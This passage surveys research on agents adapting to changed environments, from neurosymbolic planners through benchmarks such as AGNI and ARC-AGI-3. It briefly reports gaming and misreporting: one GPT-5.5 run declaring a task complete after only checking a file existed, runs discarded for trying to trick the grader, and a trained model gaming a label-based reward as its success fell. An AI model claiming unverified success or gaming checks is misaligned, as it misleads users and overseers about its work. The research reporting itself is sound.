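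Solving the rubber problem leaves the agent at the rubber tree, which is unbreakable. The next step in its plan is to break a tree, so it goes through a second round of learning.

In 2022 the agent stored only the policy and ran it whenever the old operator failed. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, a 2024 paper, added the step to a new operator. In the rubber example, it would come to roughly this:

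- preconditions: the facts that held where the old operator failed, such as having a tap and facing the tree;
- effects: the agent has rubber;
- execution: the learned policy.

### How much practice agents need

RAPid-Learn took about 28,500 steps to adapt to the rubber tree. Two conventional learners, which had trained on the ordinary task and then continued learning, did not adapt. In four other tests, the fastest version of RAPid-Learn needed between 1,300 and 4,400 steps, and the better conventional learner needed 38 to 75 times as many.

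Results were less favorable in NovelGym, the test environment that Goel and colleagues published in 2024. It compares agents in four phases. An agent first masters the ordinary task. The experimenters then change the environment and measure the immediate drop in the agent's success rate. Next, the agent practices until it meets a set standard. Finally, the experimenters measure its success rate again and count the steps it now takes to complete the task. In SAIL-ON's trials, by contrast, every game after the change counted toward the score, so agents that learned slowly scored lower.

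The table compares RAPid-Learn with a conventional learner. Both use the learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO), and both succeeded in more than 90% of tasks after adapting.

| Change | Steps to adapt, RAPid-Learn | Steps to adapt, conventional | Extra steps per task, RAPid-Learn | Extra steps per task, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 | 117 | 63 |
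| Traders deal only from one cell away | 96,480 | 350,880 | 123 | 89 |
| Fences surround the oak logs | 66,400 | 701,760 | 169 | 91 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,200 | 143 | 103 |

Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid agents adapted faster in every case, but their figures show that the conventional learner needed half as many steps to adapt to the fire. RAPid-Learn's final solutions were also longer in every case. It needed 1,300 to 2,350 steps to adapt to the axe in 2022 and about 68,000 in this comparison, although the two tests used different learning algorithms and versions of the task. RAPid-Learn began the comparison with a domain model that people had written, whereas the conventional learner had practiced the ordinary task for 4 million steps.

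In a fifth test, a new chest contained every ingredient for the pogo stick. RAPid-Learn never used it, because it starts learning only when an operator fails, and the old plan still worked. The conventional learner, which always explores a little, finished about three steps sooner after 24,000 steps of practice.

### Trying cheap explanations first

The 2024 architecture uses reinforcement learning only as a last resort. When an operator has some of its usual effects but not others, the agent corrects the list of effects and makes a new plan. When the operator has no effect, the agent may repeat it, then try adding preconditions one at a time, and then try other operators on the same object or the same operator on a related one. For example, if trees no longer break by hand, the agent tries holding a tool because it knows that mining other materials requires one. Guessing correctly can take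 a few attempts, whereas RAPid-Learn needed more than a thousand steps.

The team tested the architecture in Minecraft on 288 changes, 72 of which the developers had not seen. They ran three series of 50 games for each change. With symbolic methods alone, the agent made a pogo stick in 64.4% of the changed games, and adding the reinforcement learner raised this to 66.6%. The version that also modeled how other players behave correctly detected the change in the most series (88.7%, compared with 83.3%) but made a pogo stick in the fewest games (61.9%). The team ran each version only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

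The gap between detection and performance is clearer when the results are split by type of change. With symbolic methods alone, the agent correctly detected 92.2% of the series with changes to the environment but succeeded in 41.1% of the games. When the change was a new action by other players, it detected 61.1% of the series and succeeded in 94.4% of the games.

Goel and colleagues also designed four changes that the symbolic methods couldn't handle. The agent succeeded in 0 to 5% of games without the learner and 10 to 59% with it. Each series lasted at most 30,000 steps, barely more than RAPid-Learn had needed for the rubber tree, which may explain why the results weren't better.

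### Learning the rules and practicing in imagination

An agent needs less practice in the real environment if it can practice in a model. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, which learns its model as a set of rules. Each rule contains a range of values for each feature of the state, an action, and the change the action causes. The agent needs only one observation to revise a rule. For example, if stepping forward has worked in columns 2 to 4 of a grid and then works in column 5, the agent widens the range to include column 5. If it then hits a wall in column 3, it splits the range and writes a new rule for that column.

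A separate neural network chooses the agent's moves. When observations contradict a rule twice in a row, the agent starts updating both the rules and the network. The network trains on 60% real steps and 40% *imagined* ones, which the agent simulates with its current rules. With a higher share of imagined steps, the agent didn't fully recover, because the rules still contained errors.

The tests used NovGrid, software that changes small grid worlds without warning. A change may open a shorter route (a shortcut), close one (a barrier), or require a different solution of similar length (a delta). Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO alone and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of the world and trains its policy entirely on experience generated by that model. The table shows how many real steps each agent took to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three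 runs.

| Change | WorldCloner | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 980,000 | 2,250,000 | 530,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless (shortcut) | 83,000 | 139,000 | Never adapted |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 1,070,000 | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 |

WorldCloner needed between 40% and 56% fewer real steps than PPO. It saved about 1.3 million with the new key, 56,000 with the harmless lava and a million with the deadly lava. With the harmless lava, its real and imagined steps totaled 138,000, almost the same as PPO's total, so that saving came entirely from replacing real steps with imagined ones. In the two tests where DreamerV2 adapted, it needed about as few real steps as WorldCloner, or fewer, but it updated its policy hundreds of times as often.

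DreamerV2 missed the shortcut because its old route still worked. It never stepped into the lava, so its model kept predicting that the lava would be harmful. The other two agents also took more than 25,000 steps to react.

WorldCloner learns that a rule has changed much faster than it learns what to do about it. After the old key fails a couple of times, its rules no longer predict that the key will open the door. The network still takes nearly a million steps to find the other key and learn to fetch it. A planner could use the corrected rule immediately, although it too would have to find out what the other key does.

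### Curiosity and a robot arm

In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) return to planning in an imagined world. Their agent turns every new symbolic change it observes into a hypothetical operator. Predicates that changed become the operator's effects, and those that stayed the same become candidate preconditions. The agent then generalizes over objects, so after picking up an apple it can plan to pick up an orange.

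Such a plan may be wrong, so the agent uses it only to guide learning. If the plan is to turn on the light, pick up an object and put it down, the agent receives a reward for completing each step in order. Otherwise, it receives a curiosity reward equal to the squared error of a neural network that predicts the next state, which draws it toward situations it can't yet predict. If results improve, the agent lowers the cost of the plan's operators by about 5%. If they don't, it raises the cost by 5%, so the planner gradually stops choosing plans that don't help.

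Generalizing is riskiest around the change. Suppose a closed door keeps an agent from reaching a table. The agent first assumes it can reach anything except the table. Once it has reached the table with the door open, it can add the open door as a precondition for doing so.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that has to put a can in a bin. Five changes interfered with this task, including a locked door, an obstacle and a light that goes out. Agents trained until they succeeded 80% of the time or reached 500,000 steps. Lorang and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. Reinforcement learning without symbolic planning never succeeded after any of the changes.

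The comparison also included three hybrid methods: RAPid-Learn, LTL&GO and the group's own earlier HyGOAL. The new agent had the best final success rate after each of the five changes and adapted fastest to four of them. On the fifth, the locked door, HyGOAL matched its success rate and adapted faster. Overall, the new agent converged 20% faster than HyGOAL. Lorang and colleagues attribute part of this to HyGOAL's heavier computation, so the difference isn't purely due to needing less experience. The agent still needed tens of thousands of steps per change, and its planning slowed as it collected more operators.

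### New operators, old predicates

All these agents learn new ways to act or new rules about what happens, but they state them in a vocabulary that somebody else supplies.

| Method | What the agent adds | What people or the simulator supply |
|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER | Operators and policies | All predicates, including "blocked" |
| RAPid-Learn | Policies for failed operators | Predicates, and the names of new objects and actions |
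| The 2024 architecture | Operators, preconditions, effects and policies | Symbolic descriptions of the world, including new types of object |
| WorldCloner | Rules | The features of the state, the actions and the reward |
| Curiosity-Driven Imagination | Operators and policies | Entities, predicates and the program that detects them |

A new operator connects states the planner can already tell apart, while a new predicate lets it distinguish states it used to treat as the same. SPOTTER could learn to clear the door because its designers had included a predicate for a blocked door. Without that predicate, the planner would have produced a plan that failed when the agent reached the door. Reinforcement learning might still have found a way to move the ball, but the agent would have had no symbol for the result. Likewise, SPOTTER could take on the goal of reaching the square in the far room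 because "at goal" was already one of its predicates.

A learned policy can sometimes make up for a missing predicate. RAPid-Learn's planner can't express standing one block away from a tree, but its learned policy moves the agent there because the agent's sensor detects where objects are. This works only if the agent's observations contain the missing information. For example, a policy whose only input is the current Monopoly board would act the same whether or not Ann owed Ben a debt, because it has no memory of earlier moves.

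None of the five methods invents a predicate, so their results don't show how much data inventing one would take. Later researchers tried to invent predicates using language models that write domain models. Goel and colleagues call the architecture's range of representations a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and say they aren't considering agents that could extend that range.

New types of object are easier in these tests because the simulator names them. When a supplier appears in the crafting game, the 2024 agent receives a description of it as a new kind of actor. The agent tries the interactions it knows from other actors and can record a new trade as an operator. These descriptions also improve detection. The agent that received them correctly detected 83.3% of the series and raised false alarms in 3.2%, while a version that reported only what it detected in images correctly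 detected 56.6% and raised false alarms in 34.1%. An alarm from the image detector also doesn't identify the new object, so it does little to help the agent decide how to react.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

All these agents learned in simulators that let them start again after a failure. RAPid-Learn can recognize an irreversible mistake only after making it. The episode then ends, and the agent gets a fresh set of materials. The penalty is 350, so ruining the task counts the same as wasting 350 steps, which is reasonable in a game but not for a machine that could destroy itself. The agent detects a dead end by checking whether its planner can still find a plan. Damage that the domain model doesn't cover, such as wear on a motor, doesn't stop the planner from finding one, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

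Imagined practice reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't prevent the first ones. WorldCloner's rules describe deadly lava correctly only after the agent has stepped into it, and its detector requires two violations, so the lava has to destroy the agent at least twice. Curiosity can increase the danger by rewarding the agent for seeking out whatever it can't predict.

The 2024 architecture explores more cautiously. It limits how long the agent may investigate something new before returning to its task, and it uses reinforcement learning only when everything else has failed. But when the agent meets an unfamiliar actor or property, it first tries the operators that work on similar things. In the crafting game, the worst result is a lost game, but an agent using the same approach would eat the unfamiliar mushroom that Lehman and colleagues describe, because it shares features with edible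 ones.

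## 2025–2026: language-model agents in changed environments

Most of the agents in these experiments had a domain model that a person could read, written as operators, rules or equations of motion, but a *language-model agent* usually has none. It is a large language model that reads a task in ordinary words, then repeatedly writes a command and reads the result. When it saves a report in a folder, it succeeds only if the folder exists, it has permission to write there and the save command works as usual. The agent seldom states these assumptions, so they are implicit in what it does.

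HYDRA detected a heavier cart by comparing the cart's motion with a stored prediction. A language-model agent usually has no such prediction and has to notice a change from an error message or an odd result. It also has no stored value to correct, such as a jail fine of 50, so it accommodates a change by acting differently for the rest of the task. It usually has the vocabulary to describe the change, since its training text covers permissions, file formats and loans. Evaluators can't create a novelty by editing the agent's domain model, so they now have to infer its assumptions from its behavior.

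### Breaking an assumption behind a success

In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues did this for agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. They write a task as $(I, E, G)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $E$ is the environment (usually an isolated software container) and $G$ is a script that grades the result.

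A successful run $\tau$ in an environment $E$ depends on assumptions $\mathcal{A}(\tau, E)$ that the instruction doesn't guarantee. An *environmental novelty* changes $E$ into $E'$ so that one of these assumptions becomes false, while the instruction and grading stay the same and the task remains solvable. For example, a run may write its output to a folder that is read-only in $E'$. This definition is narrower than SAIL-ON's working definition because the change must break an assumption that a successful run relied on.

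Their software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 for every step:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the ordinary task eight times. If every attempt fails, AGNI drops the task.
2. The model reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence from the commands and a note on what an agent would have to notice if each assumption failed.
3. It proposes changes that would break an assumption. They may affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds.
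4. It builds the changed environment and writes a reference solution for it. This solution has to pass the grader, and the original reference solution has to fail.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times with no information about the change. At least one attempt has to pass, and every passing attempt has to show a real response to the change. If any attempt tries to trick the grader, AGNI discards the change.

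In one task, the agent has to count the lines in log files that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the same logs in UTF-16, an encoding that puts an extra zero byte between the letters. An ordinary search then reports zero matches, without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported zeros.

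The checks exclude changes that no agent could overcome, such as the strongest sideways forces in CartPole. They also make the test depend on GPT-5.5, which supplied the assumptions and had to be able to solve every changed task. The other models mostly relied on the same assumptions. In 90.7% to 99.0% of runs on changed tasks, depending on the model and the task set, the agent used the component that AGNI had altered. At most 2.7% of a model's successful runs avoided that component.

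### How much success the changes cost

Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be the share of runs that succeed in the ordinary environment, $P_{\text{novel}}$ the share in the changed one, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ the share in the changed one when the instruction describes the change but not how to respond. The *adaptation gap* and the *recovery fraction* are

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

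If a model succeeds in 90% of ordinary runs, 60% of changed runs, and 81% of changed runs with the description, the gap is 30 points and the recovery fraction is 21/30, or 0.7.

Singh and colleagues ran seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts per task and at most 32 turns per attempt. On ET-eval, average success fell from 84.1% in the ordinary environments to 53.4% in the changed ones. The corresponding averages were 63.6% and 37.6% for TB-Lite, and 56.2% and 39.8% for Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the results on ET-eval. Its last column gives the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach at least once.

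| Model | Ordinary | Changed | Gap | Share of success lost | Runs with a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% | 40.7% |
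| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% | 28.1% |

Success on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably predict success after a change. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary tasks, but about 12 points worse on the changed ones.

The gap needs to be read alongside the ordinary score, because a model that rarely succeeds on the ordinary tasks has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 had a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 points against 29.3) but lost a larger share of its successes (about two thirds against less than two fifths).

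The averages depend on how the changes were selected, so they don't estimate how much a typical software update would lower performance. AGNI keeps only changes that make the original solution fail, and Singh and colleagues chose the final pairs to include changes that hurt two smaller models a little, moderately or a lot. GPT-5.5 rated how plausible the changes were in practice and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5.

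These agents recover with far less experience than the reinforcement learners needed. On ET-eval, the three models with the smallest gaps used 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average in the changed environment, while RAPid-Learn took about 28,500 steps to adapt to the new rubber tree. The comparison is loose because a language model has probably read about UTF-16 many times, and RAPid-Learn had no information about rubber trees.

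### From noticing a change to acting on it

When the instruction described the change, agents recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% depending on the model. In SAIL-ON's final phase, by contrast, characterizing a novelty didn't significantly improve adaptation. One likely reason is that AGNI's descriptions state exactly what changed, which SAIL-ON's category labels didn't. Another likely reason is that an agent with the description can plan for the change from its first command instead of using up turns on a strategy that can't work.

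To find out where the other runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn on the changed ET-eval tasks. An agent *recognizes* a novelty when it treats the evidence as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies the cause, and *revises* its strategy when a different method gets past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the novelty about equally often:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
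|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

When GPT-5.5 recognized a change, it almost always found a way around it, while Grok-4.20 did so about three times in five. Agents in the Monopoly tests also detected changes well but performed poorly, though they often had no way to represent the new rule, whereas Grok-4.20 could have put the changes it faced into words. GPT-5.5 ran with a high level of extended reasoning and Grok-4.20 ran with none, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and succeeded in 74.2% of changed runs.

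Raising the reasoning level from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium level, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at the high level.

In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background. Agents normally do this with a utility called nohup, which AGNI had replaced with a script that does not start the server. In one run, the model read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In the other, it got the same error but kept trying commands that used nohup.

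Every model succeeded more often when it revised its strategy after diagnosing the change than when it revised without a diagnosis (96% versus 68% of runs for GPT-5.5, and 64% versus 20% for Grok-4.20). This fits Langley's view that repair depends on diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to get around. The model that labeled the steps in each run was also given the run's result, which may have influenced its labels, although its instructions required evidence from the run itself.

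Some changes produce no error unless the agent looks for one. In one task, the agent had to build a login service, and AGNI added a setting that stops the finished program from starting. Singh and colleagues describe two runs in which GPT-5.5 built the program. In one, it launched the program, read the error and fixed the problem. In the other, it checked that the file existed and declared the task complete.

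### Useful surprises that agents ignore

AGNI's changes block the agent's way, which gives it a reason to investigate. Other changes leave the old plan working but add a better option, like the chest of ingredients in NovelGym that RAPid-Learn never used. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted the complete solution to each task in the environment to test whether language-model agents use such opportunities. In two benchmarks the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third it was an extra command, described in the help text as returning the complete solution.

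The table gives the range across three models: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A that the team had trained further.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied terminal tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, calendars and other everyday apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

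In AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B read about the command in 97.5% of runs but called it in 0.5%. Renaming the file made little difference, even when the new name was an instruction to read the file first.

Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to check whether agents were deliberately avoiding the solution in runs where they saw it but didn't use it, for example because they suspected a trap or considered it cheating. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion in the agents' reasoning, and on every benchmark it found a stated preference for the agent's own approach in less than 5% of these runs. On SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of them. The check would have missed any avoidance that the agents left out of their written reasoning. But agents used the solution more often when they reasoned more, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate avoidance.

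The agents could use the information when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 37% of runs. The rate rose to 53% when the model was prompted, at the moment of discovery, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, and to 95% when the task included an instruction to run the file. Extra tools reduced use of the solution. With a dedicated file editor on SWE-Bench, the same model solved more tasks but used the planted solution in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing immediately instead of looking around.

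The studies all tested GPT-OSS-120B, and its behavior in each is consistent with an agent that looks for what its plan needs and gives little attention to anything else, such as a helpful file that doesn't interrupt the plan the way an error message does. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper from November, argues that current language-model agents vary their actions randomly and don't update a model of their surroundings. It proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for systems that keep such a model, improve it through interaction and use it to choose their actions. Engländer and colleagues support this distinction with their finding that making GPT-OSS-120B's choices more random had almost no effect on how often it used the solutions.

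### Training for change

Singh and colleagues also tested whether further training closes the adaptation gap. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than those in the main comparison, on 8,000 terminal tasks using two methods. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. For some versions, the team replaced half of the ordinary tasks with tasks that AGNI had changed. In the *paired* version, the model practiced each task in both its ordinary and its changed environment. The reported results are for ET-eval.

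| Training | Ordinary | Changed | Gap | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, half changed, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, half changed, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

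Training in ordinary environments raised scores on both ordinary and changed tasks but widened the gap between them. With GRPO, the model lost the same share of its successes to the changes as it had before training, so the wider gap reflects its higher ordinary score. ECHO reduced that share without training in changed environments, and it succeeded on changed tasks almost as often as GRPO trained with unpaired changes. Learning to predict a command's output may help a model notice when that output is wrong, but this experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

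Training on changed environments helped more clearly. Compared with GRPO on ordinary tasks, it more than doubled success on changed tasks and narrowed the gap by at least 15 points. On TB-Lite, however, paired training raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%, so most of the benefit was limited to tasks like those in training.

For the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The team then tried rewarding these behaviors directly. One reward gave credit for trying a new fix after a failure and a "diagnose" or "revise" label. The model soon used one of these labels within two commands after 88% of failures, up from 32%. But its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and more of its commands failed. The reward depended on the labels and the commands, not on whether a diagnosis was correct.

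Engländer and colleagues had less success with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good runs. They tried three kinds of examples, including runs in which files disappeared and came back, and none made agents use planted solutions more often. A model trained narrowly on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first attempt than one trained on varied terminal tasks (44% against 35%), but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). In AGNI's changed environments the old method fails, so reinforcement learning directly favors runs that find another one. The incentive to use a planted solution is much weaker, because the agent can often succeed without it.

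Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to recovery from single, curated changes in terminal tasks. They say their results don't establish that agents adapt reliably when several things change, when tasks are very long or when use is open-ended. They also acknowledge that using language models to build and evaluate the tests may introduce biases their checks don't catch, and that cost restricted the training experiments to a few models.

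The tested version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a new model for the hardest projects. The size of the adaptation gap for this newer generation is unknown, but models have improved quickly on another test of unfamiliar environments.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It is told that it is playing a game and should win, but it is not given the rules or a description of the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten human testers completed every level without having seen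 the game before.

The score rewards learning from few actions. If a person typically needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limited bonus for using fewer actions than the person. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels contributes only a fifteenth of the total. An agent that finished just the first level of every game would score 6.7% at human speed, but only 0.27% if it took five times as many actions, which is about where the foundation stops a run.

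At launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. GPT-5.5, released later, scored 0.43%, although it succeeded in about three quarters of the changed terminal tasks on ET-eval.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models most often failed because they learned what a single action did but not how to use it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by the fourth move that one key turned a container, and saw two moves later that another poured paint, but it never concluded that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the target picture. The models also mistook games for ones they knew, such as Breakout. Sometimes a wrong theory was good enough to pass the first level, and the model kept it on the second, which required the real rule.

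Scores then rose within months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with an adapted setup (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *Results*, which includes adapted runs, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

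Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that all the winning solutions can run offline.

The two setups use the same games, so scores in the standard setup still depend heavily on how well a model keeps track of what it has learned. The AGNI results call for similar caution because Singh and colleagues ran all seven models in one fixed setup, and an adapted setup might change the gaps.

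GPT-6 Astra also came close to building a domain model. It wrote compact notes on the rules, object positions and its planned moves. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a simulator for a maze game with moving guards and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* requires a model that an agent improves through interaction and acts on, and these runs come close to that, at least in games that leave the agent no other way to win.

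### What the two tests leave out

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar world, and how much experience it needs. AGNI tests neither, because its instructions state the goal, its environments are ordinary computers, and its main score does not depend on how many commands the agent used. Finding the rules was apparently the main difficulty in ARC-AGI-3, as it was in *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with hidden rules. When the researchers supplied the rules, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every game but one.

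AGNI measures whether an agent gives up an assumption that is usually correct. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that it has to explore, whereas an agent in a terminal has no reason to suspect that nohup won't work, and checking would be wasteful in most environments. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this when a theory from one level fails on the next, but its rules don't change without warning. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, closed-ended mechanics and goals. A score of 100% is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence that it will notice when a familiar tool stops behaving as expected.

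Neither test measures false alarms the way SAIL-ON's trials did. An agent that suspected every tool could do well on AGNI's changed tasks while wasting effort on the ordinary ones, and the adaptation gap wouldn't reflect that wasted effort unless the agent ran out of turns.

### Language models that revise a planner's vocabulary

A language model can also invent new predicates for a planner, which none of the earlier hybrid agents could do. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) presents TAPAS, a system in which three language-model agents each write part of the planner's input. One writes the domain, which includes object types, properties and actions, another writes the starting state, and the third writes the goal. A classical planner then searches for a plan.

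In their example, the domain contains blocks named b1, b2 and b3, and a user asks for the blue block on top of the red one. The domain has no colors, so no combination of its predicates can express the goal. TAPAS proceeds as follows:

1. The agent that writes the goal finds that color is missing and requests a new property.
2. The agent that writes the domain adds the property.
3. The agent that writes the starting state records each block's color. If the description doesn't give the colors, it can ask the user.
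4. The goal agent writes the goal with the new property, and the planner solves the problem.

The language model invents the actions in the domain, so they may not match anything the robot can do. Another agent therefore takes the plan, translated into ordinary language, and picks a suitable robot skill for each step.

Babu and colleagues tested TAPAS on seven standard planning domains. With GPT-4o, it solved 57% to 100% of the problems in each domain, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 95% to 100%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it solved no problems in four of the domains. These figures mostly measure how well the models write a domain from a description. The agents seldom had to request a revision, and did so mainly in a bartending domain that lacked properties for cocktail ingredients.

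In the block example, the user's request contains the word "blue", so the goal agent only has to notice that the domain has no counterpart for it. Ann's loan is harder because the goal of winning at Monopoly doesn't mention debt, and the old domain can still express that goal. An agent would have to infer the new relation from a $300 transfer and a repayment several turns later. A language model could propose "owes" as a predicate, but something in the observed game would have to prompt it to look for one.

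## When the goal is stated in terms that no longer fit

TAPAS could add colors to its planner's vocabulary because the user's request contained the word "blue". Even when the vocabulary contains every word in a goal, a change in the world can make the goal hard to interpret.

### One instruction, three changes

Suppose a user tells a crafting agent to "store all the wood in the chest". Trees in this game yield a single kind of item, wood, and the agent's planner writes the goal as

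$$\forall x\,[\text{wood}(x) \rightarrow \text{in}(x, \text{chest})],$$

which means that every item of wood is in the chest. The game's developers could then make any of these changes:

- *New means.* The chest gets a lock, and the agent needs a key to open it.
- *A borderline object.* Bamboo starts to grow. It burns like wood, and the agent can turn it into sticks but not into planks.
- *A lost referent.* A word's referent is the thing it names. Trees now yield fiber and resin, and the game no longer contains any wood.

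In the lock example, the goal still describes the result the user wants, and the agent only has to find a new way to reach it. SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn learn the new steps needed in such cases.

The agent can learn what the bamboo does by experimenting with it, but not whether the user meant to include it in the goal. A user who wants fuel probably would include it, while one who wants planks wouldn't. The planner finds a workable plan under either reading, so no action fails and no prediction turns out wrong. An agent that looks for novelty only when something fails would never discover that it had chosen between two readings of the goal.

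With fiber and resin, the formula becomes true in every state because no wood is left outside the chest. The planner returns an empty plan, and the agent reports success without doing anything. If the user had asked for ten pieces of wood in the chest, no plan would exist, and the agent could at least detect that something was wrong. It still couldn't determine whether to store the fiber, the resin or both.

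### What the experiments changed

In 2019 the Defense Sciences Office expected some tests to change the goal. It listed a game's objectives among the things a novelty generator might alter, and suggested plotting an agent's performance against the number of chess moves it had made since an objective changed.

The published tests mostly kept the objective and its score fixed, so they measured whether agents could find new ways to reach the same goal. Thai and colleagues reported win rates in Monopoly before and after each change. The earlier agent of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues revised the function it used to value positions during play, but only to better judge which positions lead to winning, and the evaluators still counted wins. Singh and colleagues' definition of adaptation also fixes the objective, because it requires the agent to complete the original task.

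The "goals" level of SAIL-ON's hierarchy doesn't fill this gap. It mainly covers the goals of other agents. According to Molineaux and colleagues, the program's guidelines didn't require tests to change the tested agent's own goal. If a teammate tells an agent its new goal, the agent has to follow it but doesn't have to infer it.

The Angry Birds tests of Gamage and colleagues show what the level could mean in practice. The researchers treat an air current that starts to push objects down as an agent whose goal has changed, but the player still has to destroy all the pigs. If the same current becomes stronger, they classify that as an actions novelty, although for the player both are changes in a force.

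A brief search found no SAIL-ON experiment that scored agents on working out a new goal for themselves. ARC-AGI-3 makes agents infer the goal of each game, but they start with no goal except to win, so they never have to reinterpret an instruction written for a different world.

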